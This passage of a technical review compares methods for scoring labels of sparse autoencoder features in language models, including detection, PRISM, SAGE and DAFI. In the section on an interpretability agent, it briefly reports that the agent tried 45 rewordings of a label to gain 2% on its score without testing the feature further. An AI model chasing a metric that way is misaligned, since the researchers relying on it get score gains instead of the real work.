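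### Patterns that a computer can check

Even detection takes a lot of computation if the aim is to measure a label's precision on ordinary text. A feature may be active in so few passages that a tester has to check thousands of inactive ones to find the label's false positives. Gao and colleagues avoided this computation by using explanations that can be scored without a language model.

The method is a version of Neuron to Graph, which describes a feature as a collection of short token patterns. It takes a text that activates the feature and removes tokens from the beginning, keeping the shortest ending that still activates the feature. If a remaining token can be replaced without stopping the activation, its position becomes a wildcard that matches any token. For the feature that activates on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop", the patterns might be those two phrases.

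A computer can measure precision by searching a large body of text for the patterns and counting how often the feature is active where they match. To measure recall, Gao and colleagues built the patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and checked how many of another 16 the patterns matched. Because the sample is random, it reflects how often weak and strong activations occur.

Like counting tokens, this method suits only features that depend on particular words, so a low score may mean only that token patterns can't describe what the feature responds to. The method also tests the patterns themselves, so it can't establish the precision of a label written in ordinary English.

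### Predicting the quantile

In a recent variant, the scorer estimates how strong an activation is without having to give a value for every token. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used it in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* to choose features for a system that detects AI-generated text. The labels had to be reliable so that an auditor could understand why the system had flagged a document.

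For each feature, the team ranks documents by their highest activation and divides them into quantiles, with a separate group for inactive documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writes a label of at most 20 words from ten documents sampled across these groups. It then reads the label and 50 documents and predicts which group each came from. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true groups. The team sets a minimum score, such as 0.7, and builds the detector only from features that reach it.

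This test makes it harder for a label to score well by describing only the strongest activations. Suppose the test uses the same number of documents from each of ten deciles and from an inactive group, and each active document contains one activating token. For the invented feature, the label "A" would score about 0.46, because the scorer would place nearly all the B documents in the inactive group. The label "A or B" would score only slightly higher, at 0.50, because it separates active from inactive documents but doesn't indicate how strongly the feature activates.

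Even the label "A, and more weakly B" would score only about 0.65. With it, the scorer could place A above B and B above inactive text, but couldn't rank the B documents, which fill most of the deciles. With a minimum score of 0.7, the detector would exclude this feature under any of the three labels. That is sensible for an auditing tool, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong, because the feature's strength may vary for reasons a short description can't capture.

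Sampling by quantile also doesn't guarantee that the explainer's examples show what caused a weak activation. Dugan and colleagues mark a token in these examples only if its activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum. This threshold would leave about half of the invented feature's B tokens unmarked, although each would be at the centre of its snippet.

Removing features with low scores can reduce a detector's accuracy. On one test set of unfamiliar text, requiring a score of at least 0.7 lowered the AUROC from 0.942 to 0.882 for a detector built from existing autoencoders. The AUROC fell only from 0.959 to 0.953 with autoencoders that the team had trained further on the kind of text they wanted to classify.

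### Easy and hard inactive examples

Activating examples from the whole activation range can show that a label is too narrow. To show that a label is too broad, a tester also needs inactive text that resembles the activating text. For example, if a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", the label "the word stop" will appear correct unless the test texts include "stop" in other contexts. EleutherAI warns that simulation is biased toward recall, which makes overly broad labels look better than they should.

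Adding random inactive passages barely helps to expose a label that is too broad. Suppose that one in 200 of them contains "stop". A test with 100 activating and 100 random inactive passages would then include at least one false alarm only about 39% of the time, and the broad label would have an expected accuracy of 99.75%. For the same label and feature, accuracy would fall to 50% if all 100 inactive passages contained "stop" in other phrases, and to about 75% with an equal mix of the two kinds.

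Random passages also give little information about rare errors. If a scorer makes no false alarms on 100 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. For a rarely active feature, a 3% rate would produce far more false alarms than real activations.

Hard inactive examples are most useful when they test something the label leaves unspecified. If a label names a word, as in the "stop" case, the tester can look for that word in other contexts, as Bricken and colleagues did. If it names a subject, the tester can look for passages on related subjects, or on the same subject where the feature is inactive. In fuzzing, the tester can similarly mark inactive tokens in an activating passage, such as the other parts of a link.

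Paulo and colleagues suggest finding hard examples automatically by looking for features with similar decoder directions. Text that activates a similar feature, but not the one under study, could show whether the label distinguishes the two. They cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish similar features, but they didn't test the idea in their own pipeline.

The suggestion makes it harder to compare dictionaries fairly. A larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several specific ones, so the most similar feature may be much closer in meaning than it would be in a smaller dictionary. The larger dictionary's labels would then be tested on harder examples. For a fairer comparison, a tester could use the same inactive passages for both dictionaries, or report the results on random and hard examples separately.

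In the invented case, harder inactive examples would not help reveal the flaw in the label "A". All of its errors are on passages that activate the feature, so its accuracy would stay at about 55%.

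## Labels from top examples compared with labels from the full range

Paulo and colleagues also used their test on more than 500 Gemma features to check whether an explainer writes better labels when it reads examples from the whole activation range. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels from the top examples, from a random sample of activating examples, and from a sample spread over activation quantiles. As before, it scored each label on 100 activating examples, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones. Only the examples shown to the explainer differed, so they should account for any difference in scores.

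The table gives the median scores, and the last column shows how widely the fuzzing scores vary between features:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Middle half of fuzzing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| From quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| None (random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.45 to 0.57 |

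Labels from the full range had higher median scores than labels from top examples in fuzzing and detection, but only by two to four points. Scores vary far more than that between features. With quantile sampling, the middle half of the fuzzing scores spans 18 points. The medians also don't show how often the full-range label is better for the same feature.

As a rough check, we can treat the rows as separate samples of 500 features. The four-point gap in fuzzing is then nearly four standard errors, and the two-point gap in detection is less than two standard errors. The fuzzing gain is probably real, but the detection gain could be due to chance. Comparing the labels feature by feature would be a more sensitive test.

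Random and quantile sampling gave almost the same results, which is not surprising with 40 examples per feature. A random sample of that size contains four examples from each decile on average and has a 1.5% chance of missing any given decile.

Labels written from the top examples got higher embedding scores than labels written from the full range. This may be because the score only requires activating passages to be more similar to the label than inactive ones are. A passage about another bridge is closer to the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" than random text is, so the narrow label still scores well. A scorer that has to answer yes or no would probably reject the same passage.

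### What the accuracy score hides

Because the test has equal numbers of activating and inactive examples, accuracy in detection is a simple average:

```
accuracy = (label recall + label specificity) / 2
```

Paulo and colleagues found that labels from top examples were better than labels from the full range at rejecting inactive text, but missed more of the activating text. Accuracy fell towards the lowest activation deciles for both kinds of label, but more steeply for labels from top examples. This kind of trade-off may not show in a single score, because a label can gain ten points of recall, lose ten points of specificity and keep the same score.

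Labels from top examples lose more accuracy at lower activations than labels from the full range, and the extra loss comes from using only top examples. The loss that labels from the full range still show must have another cause, because the explainer was given weak examples too. Those examples may have had no common subject, as happens with interference. The explainer may also have left them out of the label, since it was prompted for one concise pattern.

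The difference in recall would have disappeared if the team had scored the labels only on the strongest examples, as earlier studies often did. But the decile test favours the full-range labels, because it counts every activation equally and its activating examples have the same mix of strengths as the ones the full-range explainer read. A test that gave strong activations more weight could narrow the gap or reverse it.

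Which label is more useful depends on what it is for. Suppose that a feature activates on 1,000 of a million passages, and that a narrow and a broad label perform as follows:

| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 70% |
| Specificity | 98% | 85% |
| Accuracy in a balanced test | 74% | 77.5% |
| Activating passages found | 500 | 700 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 149,850 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 0.5% |

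The broad label scores higher on the balanced test but produces more than seven times as many false alarms. Someone who wants to know why the feature is active needs a label with high recall, while someone predicting which new texts will activate it has more reason to choose the narrow label.

### The buffer feature and the food feature

Paulo and colleagues publish two cases that point in opposite directions. In both, the full-range label comes from randomly sampled examples.

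| Feature | Label written from | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer (layer 8) | Top examples | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffer (layer 8) | Full range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food (layer 32) | Top examples | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food (layer 32) | Full range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The label from the first feature's top examples describes the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, in physical, chemical or digital settings. The label from the full range also covers zones and cushions, as well as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy".

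If these scores come from the standard balanced test, each is the average of recall and specificity. The narrow label scored 0.74, so if it correctly rejected every inactive passage, it recognised only 48% of the activating ones. The full-range label scored 0.93, so its recall and specificity must both be at least 86%.

"Buffer", "buffs" and "Buffy" share their first four letters, so the feature may respond mainly to spelling. The strongest examples apparently also shared a meaning, and the explainer's label described that meaning. "Words beginning with 'buff'" would be shorter than either label and might be just as accurate, unless the feature also activates on text about cushions.

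For the second feature, the label from the top examples is about food, including leftovers, eating, serving and storage. The full-range label is about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which appear in almost any English sentence. The full-range label has a detection score of 0.54, close to the 0.51 of a random label.

By the same arithmetic, the food label's recall is at least 78%. Of the 100 activating passages, 50 come from the lowest five deciles, so the label matched at least 28 of those even if all its misses were there. The feature therefore seems to be about food through much of its range. The random sample probably contained the pattern, but the explainer didn't find it.

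A more capable explainer might have noticed the food, so a vague full-range label may be worth rewriting with a better model or prompt. A narrow label needs different examples, because no explainer could have discovered "Buffy" from examples that contained only buffers.

Writing both labels and keeping the one with the higher score would have given good results for both features. Detection takes little enough compute to run on a second label, although writing that label takes additional compute. The final score should come from fresh examples, because picking the higher of two noisy scores overstates how good the chosen label is.

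### Mixing strong and weak examples

An explainer can also read strongly and weakly activating examples together. The strong examples should make the main pattern clear, and the weaker ones should show how far it extends. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used such a mix on features from eight language models. Their paper is mainly about massive activations, unusually large values in a few positions of the activation vector that can distort rankings of which features matter most to the model. They used the labels to check whether the top-ranked features were interpretable.

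For each feature, the explainer reads up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the activating examples, for a total of up to 30. If the ten strongest all fall in the top quartile, that quartile supplies half of the full sample and the two lowest quartiles together supply a third. Each example consists of the target token and up to 32 tokens before it. The explainer then writes a one-sentence label.

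Delisle and Tan score the labels on up to 50 activating examples from across the quartiles and 50 random inactive ones. They also use up to 50 harder inactive examples, on which another feature with a similar decoder direction is active, as Paulo and colleagues had suggested. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, alternate as explainer and scorer.

For ordinary autoencoders, the average AUROC across 100 randomly chosen features per model ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 with random inactive examples, and from 0.64 to 0.71 with the harder ones. Many labels were evidently still too broad to distinguish a feature from a similar one, although the explainer had seen plenty of strong examples. Delisle and Tan used the same mix of top examples and quantiles throughout, so their scores don't show whether the mix works better than either alone.

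The mix of examples also doesn't help if the feature has no clear meaning. In GPT-2, Qwen's labels for the 100 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had an average AUROC of 0.47, compared with 0.75 for random features. Many of the top-ranked features help reconstruct a single dominant direction in the activations, and a different random seed produces a different set of them. In an autoencoder trained without that direction, the average for the most important features rose to 0.73.

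### Choosing the evidence by type of feature

The buffer and food features also seem to need different amounts of context, because the buffer feature may depend on a few letters while the food feature depends on what the passage is about. Routing means identifying the type of feature, then giving the explainer the evidence that suits it.

An embedding model can do the sorting with little compute. It compares a feature's examples with one another at three lengths: the activating token alone, a few tokens around it, and a longer passage. The router chooses the length at which the examples are most similar to one another, relative to examples from other features, and the explainer receives only text of that length.

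A router can choose the wrong type. For example, if a feature activates on "stop" only in "don't stop" and "can't stop", the single tokens are all identical, so the router might select them and the explainer would write the label "the word stop", which is too broad. A router that is given only top examples can also choose a type that fits only the highest activations.

For some features, no sample of activating text is very informative. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and the feature's label scored only 0.6 in detection. A router could give the explainer a list of the tokens that such a feature makes more likely, instead of activating text.

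### PRISM: several labels for one feature

If a feature responds to unrelated things, a single label has to be either narrow or broad. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, PRISM, that avoids this choice by giving every feature five labels. PRISM works on neurons as well as sparse autoencoder features.

PRISM runs web text through the subject model in excerpts of 512 tokens and averages the feature's activation over each excerpt. It takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly between the 99th percentile of these averages and the maximum. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means clustering sorts the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then reads the 20 excerpts with the highest averages in each group, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a label for that group.

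To score a label, a language model writes ten texts that match it. The AUROC compares the feature's average activation on these texts with its average on 1,000 random texts. Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 features per model:

| Features | One label from five top examples | Best other single-label method | PRISM, average of five labels | PRISM, best of five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | – | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
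| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 autoencoder | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The missing GPT-2 XL entry has a published value of 0.53, but this appears to be a copying error. The value and its accompanying percentage are the same as those for GPT-2 Small, and the percentage equals 7 out of 59, although the GPT-2 XL test used 60 neurons.

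PRISM's best label clearly scores highest for neurons, but partly because PRISM gets five attempts. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly above the 0.64 for OpenAI's single labels. A fairer comparison limits PRISM to one group, and therefore one label. That label scored 0.75, still above OpenAI's 0.64, though the two methods also used different explainers. With ten groups, PRISM's best label scored 0.88, but the average fell to 0.61.

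For sparse autoencoder features, PRISM's best label has no clear advantage in the table. It ties with another method on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it scores lower than a single label written from five top examples, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The test may be poorly suited to sparse features, because many of the texts written from the labels may not activate them at all. For 71% of the GPT-2 Small features, average activation was no higher on texts written from even the best label than on random text.

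The best score and the average also don't show how much of a feature's activity the five labels cover together. One could measure this by predicting that the feature is active whenever any of the labels fits, but this would raise both recall and false alarms. If each label wrongly accepted 5% of inactive passages, independently of the others, the five together would wrongly accept 23%.

### When the groups reflect subjects

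PRISM groups excerpts by their overall content, which may not be what activates the feature. For example, one label for a GPT-2 Small feature covers financial institutions, people's names and technical terms for medical scans, another covers a person's name containing "ib", and a third covers IBM and cystic fibrosis. "IBM" and "fibrosis" both contain the letters "ib", so the feature may just respond to those letters. If so, PRISM has split one pattern into several subjects, and a reader could easily mistake the feature for a polysemantic one.

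The same problem affects PRISM's polysemanticity score, which is the average similarity between the five labels. A low score is supposed to indicate that a feature has several meanings, but labels can also differ because the same word occurs in texts on different subjects. In a small study, seven people wrote their own labels for eight features and rated how similar those labels were. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's scores. But the participants worked from the groups that PRISM had formed, so the study couldn't test whether the grouping was right.

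### Whether PRISM reaches weak activations

The top 1% of excerpts sounds like a very narrow range, but for a sparse feature it depends on how often the feature is active. If its activations are scattered randomly through the text, the excerpts that PRISM can sample are as follows:

| Tokens that activate the feature | Excerpts with at least one activation | Activating excerpts within the top 1% |
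|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 14% | The top 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | The top 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | All |

For very rare features, PRISM samples from the whole activation range, but for more common ones it leaves out most of the activating excerpts. PRISM ranks excerpts by average activation, so an excerpt with 20 activations of 1 ranks above one with a single activation of 10. Some weak activations can therefore enter the sample.

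Grouping also helps if the weak examples have their own subject. Suppose the invented feature that is strong on concept A and weak on concept B is active once in each of 5% of excerpts. The top fifth of its 1,100 activating excerpts would contain about 94 with A and 126 with B. If the clustering separated them, B would get its own label, even though the 50 strongest examples are all A. Anything that appeared only below the top fifth would still be missing, and within each group the explainer receives only the 20 excerpts with the highest averages.

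Kopf and colleagues tried writing labels from lower parts of the range, but only for GPT-2 XL neurons. They divided all the excerpts into quartiles by average activation. Labels from the top quartile scored as well as labels from the top 1%, with the best of five scoring 0.85 and the average 0.65. So for these neurons, PRISM could sample much more widely without lowering its scores. In the three lower quartiles, the best label scored between 0.69 and 0.74 and the average label between 0.53 and 0.56, not far above labels taken from other neurons.

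Kopf and colleagues conclude that description quality rises with activation strength, but they score a label by whether texts generated from it activate the neuron more than random text does. An accurate label for the lowest quartile should produce texts that activate the neuron less than random text does, so it would score below 0.5. The low scores therefore don't show whether the labels described their own excerpts correctly. Detection within each quartile would be a better test.

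PRISM is also slow, taking about nine minutes per feature to write the five labels on one high-end GPU. At that rate, labelling a dictionary of 131,000 features one at a time would take more than two years. Processing many features together should reduce this considerably, since the text needs to pass through the subject model only once for all of them.

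## Testing labels with new text and interventions

A label applies to any text the subject model might read, but scoring it on a stored dataset tests it only on the text in that dataset. Suppose a feature responds to the letters "coff", and of every 100 words in the dataset with those letters, 99 are forms of "coffee" and one is "coffin". A random sample of 40 activating examples would have a 67% chance of not including "coffin", and such a sample would give the explainer no evidence against the label "references to coffee". The label would also score well, because it fits 99% of the activating text. Sampling the whole activation range might not help, since "coffin" could activate the feature as strongly as "coffee".

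A tester who suspects this mistake can write a sentence about a coffin and run it through the subject model to see whether the feature activates. The tester can also intervene by changing the feature's activation, then observe how the model's output changes. That effect can't be determined only from text that activates the feature.

### How often a feature activates on similar text

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses new text to test features instead of labels. It measures a feature's sensitivity, which is how often the feature activates on new texts similar to those that already activate it. If a feature activates on only half of the texts that resemble its examples, even a careful label will wrongly predict activity on the other half.

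For each feature, the team collected 15 snippets, each containing an activating token and the ten tokens on either side. Ten were top-activating examples, and the other five came from a sample weighted towards stronger activations. The team gave the snippets to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar texts. The sensitivity score is the share of these texts that activate the feature at all. The team didn't include a label with the snippets because, in early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The team thinks this happened because some labels were too general.

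The main test used a dictionary of about a million features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and most features scored well. But among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (6%) activated on five or fewer of their ten new texts, including 23 that activated on two or fewer. Ten texts is a small sample, but chance can explain only a few of these cases. If every feature had a 90% chance of activating on each new text, only about two of the 1,347 would activate on five or fewer.

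Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. The ranges below cover autoencoders with different numbers of active features per token:

| Features in the dictionary | Average sensitivity | Features excluded from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 51% |
| 1 million | 0.85 to 0.87 | 79% |

The decline persisted when the team controlled for how often features activate, and it appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs. Absorption may be part of the cause, since a larger dictionary has more specific features that can activate in place of a general one. The comparison is less certain than the narrow ranges suggest, because the test excludes many features. It leaves out those with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often stop activating when the text around the token is cut short. The scores therefore apply to fairly common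 features that don't need much context.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with features' activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated. Most of the failures therefore don't seem to come from careless writing. But a feature may depend on a detail that readers don't notice, such as how the tokeniser splits a word, and a new text may lack that detail even if it looks just like the examples.

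High sensitivity also doesn't show that a label is right. The invented feature activates strongly on concept A and weakly, but ten times as often, on concept B. Its ten top examples would all be about A. If the other five were sampled with probability proportional to activation, about three of them would be about B. Ten new texts with the same mix as these fifteen examples would include about eight on A and two on B. All ten would activate the feature, so its sensitivity would be perfect, although the label "A" fits only 9% of its activations.

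### Chosen words and the coffee features

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested labels with words and sentences of their own. They used public autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

One feature in layer 18 largely fit its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, from unrelated to clearly about coffee. It did not activate on a few coffee terms, including "portafilter" and "crema".

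Several other labels failed:

| Subject of the label | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Coffee | The feature activates on "coff", including in "coffin" |
| Morocco | The feature activates on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | The feature also activates on "exposure" in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | The feature activates after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
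| Climate change | The feature is active on more than 96% of tokens |

The first three labels describe a meaning, but each feature seems to respond to a string of letters or a single word. Testing a few well-chosen words is enough to expose such errors. The error in the climate label would be even easier to find, because almost any random sample of the feature's activations would include text on other subjects.

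Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose a list of ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture, and measured how strongly all five features activated on each list. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists. They conclude that the labels are little help in telling the features apart. But some features may need more context than the terms provide. The drinks feature, for example, depends on preceding words such as "cup of", so it is at a disadvantage in this test.

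The team chose its cases by hand and says it lacked the resources for a representative sample, so the study doesn't show how often labels fail. The cause of a failure is also sometimes unclear. The "exposure" feature, for example, may combine several concepts, or it may respond to one word that the explainer described too narrowly. The study also doesn't establish whether the unexpected activations are weaker than the expected ones, so it is better evidence that labels need testing than that they fail at lower activations.

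### Proposing, testing and revising

In *SAGE* (2025), Han, Xu and colleagues automate this kind of investigation. Their system uses GPT-5 for every step that needs a language model:

1. It reads ten top examples and proposes four possible labels.
2. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the feature.
3. The subject model processes the text, and the autoencoder gives the feature's activation.
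4. GPT-5 accepts the label, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it for another test.

The loop ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every label, or when the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds. GPT-5 then combines the accepted labels, so a polysemantic feature can receive a description with several parts.

The ordinary label for one feature of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", and the feature didn't activate on either. The revised label covers only "can't". SAGE also tested a Gemma feature labelled "locks in computer code" on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed inactive, which supports limiting the label to code.

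The team compared SAGE with single-pass labels in Neuronpedia's style. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same top examples. The table averages the published results over four layers per model, with ten features in each layer:

| Subject model | New texts that succeed: single pass | New texts that succeed: SAGE | Simulation on stored text: single pass | Simulation on stored text: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
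| GPT-OSS-20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE does much better on new text but only slightly better on stored text. This makes sense because SAGE revises a label by checking whether texts written from that label activate the feature, and the test on new text measures almost the same thing. With only 40 features per model, the size of the gain is uncertain.

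Like the main test of SAEExplainer, this one favours labels that describe only strong activations, because a new text succeeds only if its activation exceeds half of the maximum in the top examples. For the invented feature, 56 of the 100 A tokens have activations that strong, and none of the B tokens do. If new texts activate the feature about as strongly as stored ones, the label "A" would succeed 56% of the time. The more complete label "A or B" would succeed only 28% of the time if half of its texts were about B. The loop can still detect weak activations when a test happens to produce them. For example, SAGE's description of one feature for the word "terrestrial" includes a weak response to "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list.

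Texts that should activate a feature can't show that a label is too narrow. If every test sentence for "references to coffee" is about coffee, the label passes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, therefore add texts that are close to the label's subject but outside it. They take this test from *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi. Their own system, DAFI, combines the two kinds of text in one score:

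```
Act = share of texts within the label that activate the feature
Bnd = share of nearby texts outside the label that do not

input score = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)
```

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. If every text that fits the label activates the feature but 80% of the nearby texts do too, Act is 1 and Bnd is 0.2. Their ordinary average would be 0.6, but the input score is 0.33.

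On 100 Gemma features, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%, but DAFI has an advantage because it revises its labels using this score. DAFI's weakness is that it relies on a language model to generate the nearby texts. Given the label "references to coffee", a model will probably try tea before coffins, and nothing in the label would lead it to try concept B if B is unrelated to A.

DAFI can also find activating text without guessing a subject, by inserting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The ___" and recording which ones activate the feature. This search should quickly identify a feature that responds to "coff". In the 100-feature test, starting from a one-token template gave a final input score of 88.5%, only three points lower than starting from Neuronpedia's examples. But short templates can easily miss features that need several words of context, and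 adapting the templates takes further work.

These loops also require much more computation than generating a single label. DAFI uses about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, including those spent on output effects, so labelling a dictionary of 16,000 features would require more than 12 billion tokens.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each candidate label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These results are weaker evidence that revision itself improves labels than they first appear, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would come first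 80% of the time. Individual cases are more persuasive, such as a feature whose original label described technology and troubleshooting but missed that the activating text was in informal French.

### Fifty labels and an agent

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate how often ordinary pipeline labels fail. They checked labels from EleutherAI's Delphi library for the first 50 features in a dictionary of 16,000 from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A label had to cover most of a feature's activations, take account of weaker ones, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the output, and be short. By these criteria, 19 labels (38%) failed:

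| Type of failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the factually wrong labels described "short substrings", although the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". One of the unclear labels used 89 words for a pattern the researchers could describe in 14. Excluding the three style problems, 16 labels (32%) misdescribe the feature or leave something out. Even if the 50 features were a random sample, the overall failure rate, including style problems, could plausibly be anywhere between 26% and 52%.

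Parkhamchuk and Payne call the first type a failure of "sensitivity", meaning a fault in the label, whereas Tian and colleagues use the word for a property of the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne also write that Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in most interpretable features, but the figure was 6%, if "poor" means a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower.

The researchers then built an agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, to correct these failures. It could read examples from across the activation range, write texts to confirm or refute a label, and steer the subject model. Steering means adding to a feature's activation, or suppressing it, while the model writes. The researchers scored the agent's labels on 27 features, alongside Delphi's labels and some by experts in interpretability:

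| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |

The agent therefore did no better than the pipeline on average, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. It did correct some errors. Delphi had linked one feature to the preposition "on", while the agent found that the feature responds to nouns about television. But the agent also spent much of its effort on raising its score. For one feature, it tried 45 rewordings of the label to gain 2%, without running any more tests on the feature.

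This comparison is weak evidence about the value of sampling the whole range, because the agent differed from Delphi in many other ways, and Delphi can also sample by quantile. The experts' low scores are also hard to interpret. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% in detection. The experts' label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" but scored 59%. The experts' label should fit nearly all the passages that Delphi's label fits, since it includes "so far". The scorer, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5, may have misapplied the more complicated label.

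Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that many features have no short description that covers their weaker activations, so every method reaches a similar limit. The limit appears to depend on the feature. When a single token accounted for at least half of a feature's activations, the best of the three methods averaged 91.6%. When no token accounted for more than a tenth, the average was 76.7%. The researchers call this weak evidence, and each group had only five features.

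### Features that are easier to describe by their output

Seven of the 19 failures involved features that are mainly about what the model will write next. Detection does not measure how well a label describes that output. For one of these features, the experts' label, that it anticipates a word related to applications, scored 55% in detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

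The reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues found shows why such features can have poor input labels. It activates where a word related to reputation is likely to come next. The preceding texts may have little in common, so an explainer would have to work out what the subject model is about to predict in each one, which is much harder than noticing which words the feature promotes.

Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring for labels of this kind. For each prompt, the subject model writes one continuation normally and one with the intervention. A scorer model then reads each continuation and gives the probability of the label z:

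```
S = average over prompts of
    [ log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | ordinary text) ]
```

If the natural log of the label's probability is −20 after ordinary text and −12 after text with the intervention, the score for that prompt is 8. The intervention made the label about 3,000 times as likely. A vague label that fits both texts equally well scores zero. Paulo and colleagues report that this method can explain features that scores based on activating text miss.

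A stronger intervention can raise the score without making the feature any more meaningful. At an extreme strength, the model might write "reputation" over and over, which would make the feature very easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, defined as

```
σ = average over prompts of the KL divergence between
    the next-token probabilities with and without the intervention
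```

KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. The same steering coefficient would have different effects for different features. Ronge and colleagues changed the output with a coefficient of 2 for one coffee feature, while some other features had no visible effect below 10.

Another approach uses output effects to write the label as well as to test it. *Enhancing automated interpretability with output-centric feature descriptions* (2025), by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, includes a method called Token Change, which describes a feature by the tokens that an intervention makes more or less likely. According to Liu and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that combining input and output descriptions makes labels more faithful.

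DAFI keeps the two descriptions separate and adds a third explaining how they relate. Its output score adds the increases on tokens the label covers and subtracts the decreases on tokens the label wrongly includes. On 100 features, DAFI averaged 66.7% and Token Change 27.8%. But Token Change uses fewer than 5,000 language-model tokens per feature, so it may still be more practical for a large dictionary.

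Liu and colleagues then studied 215 features for which DAFI had found good input and output labels. The two labels had the same core meaning for only 29.3% of them. For 63.7%, the meanings differed but were clearly related. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. The team found no connection for the remaining 7%, which include a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

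The percentages depend on how strictly one defines "the same meaning". The team counts a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "load" and "freight" as having two meanings, but another reader might use one label for both. A language model also helped sort the features, though the team reviewed its decisions. Still, cases such as "whilst" show that a correct input label can be useless for predicting what a feature does.

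### Reading labels from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without running any text through the subject model. They compare the autoencoder's weights with the vectors that the model uses to read and write tokens:

```
input score of token t   =  w_i · e_t
output score of token t  =  norm(d_i) · u_t
```

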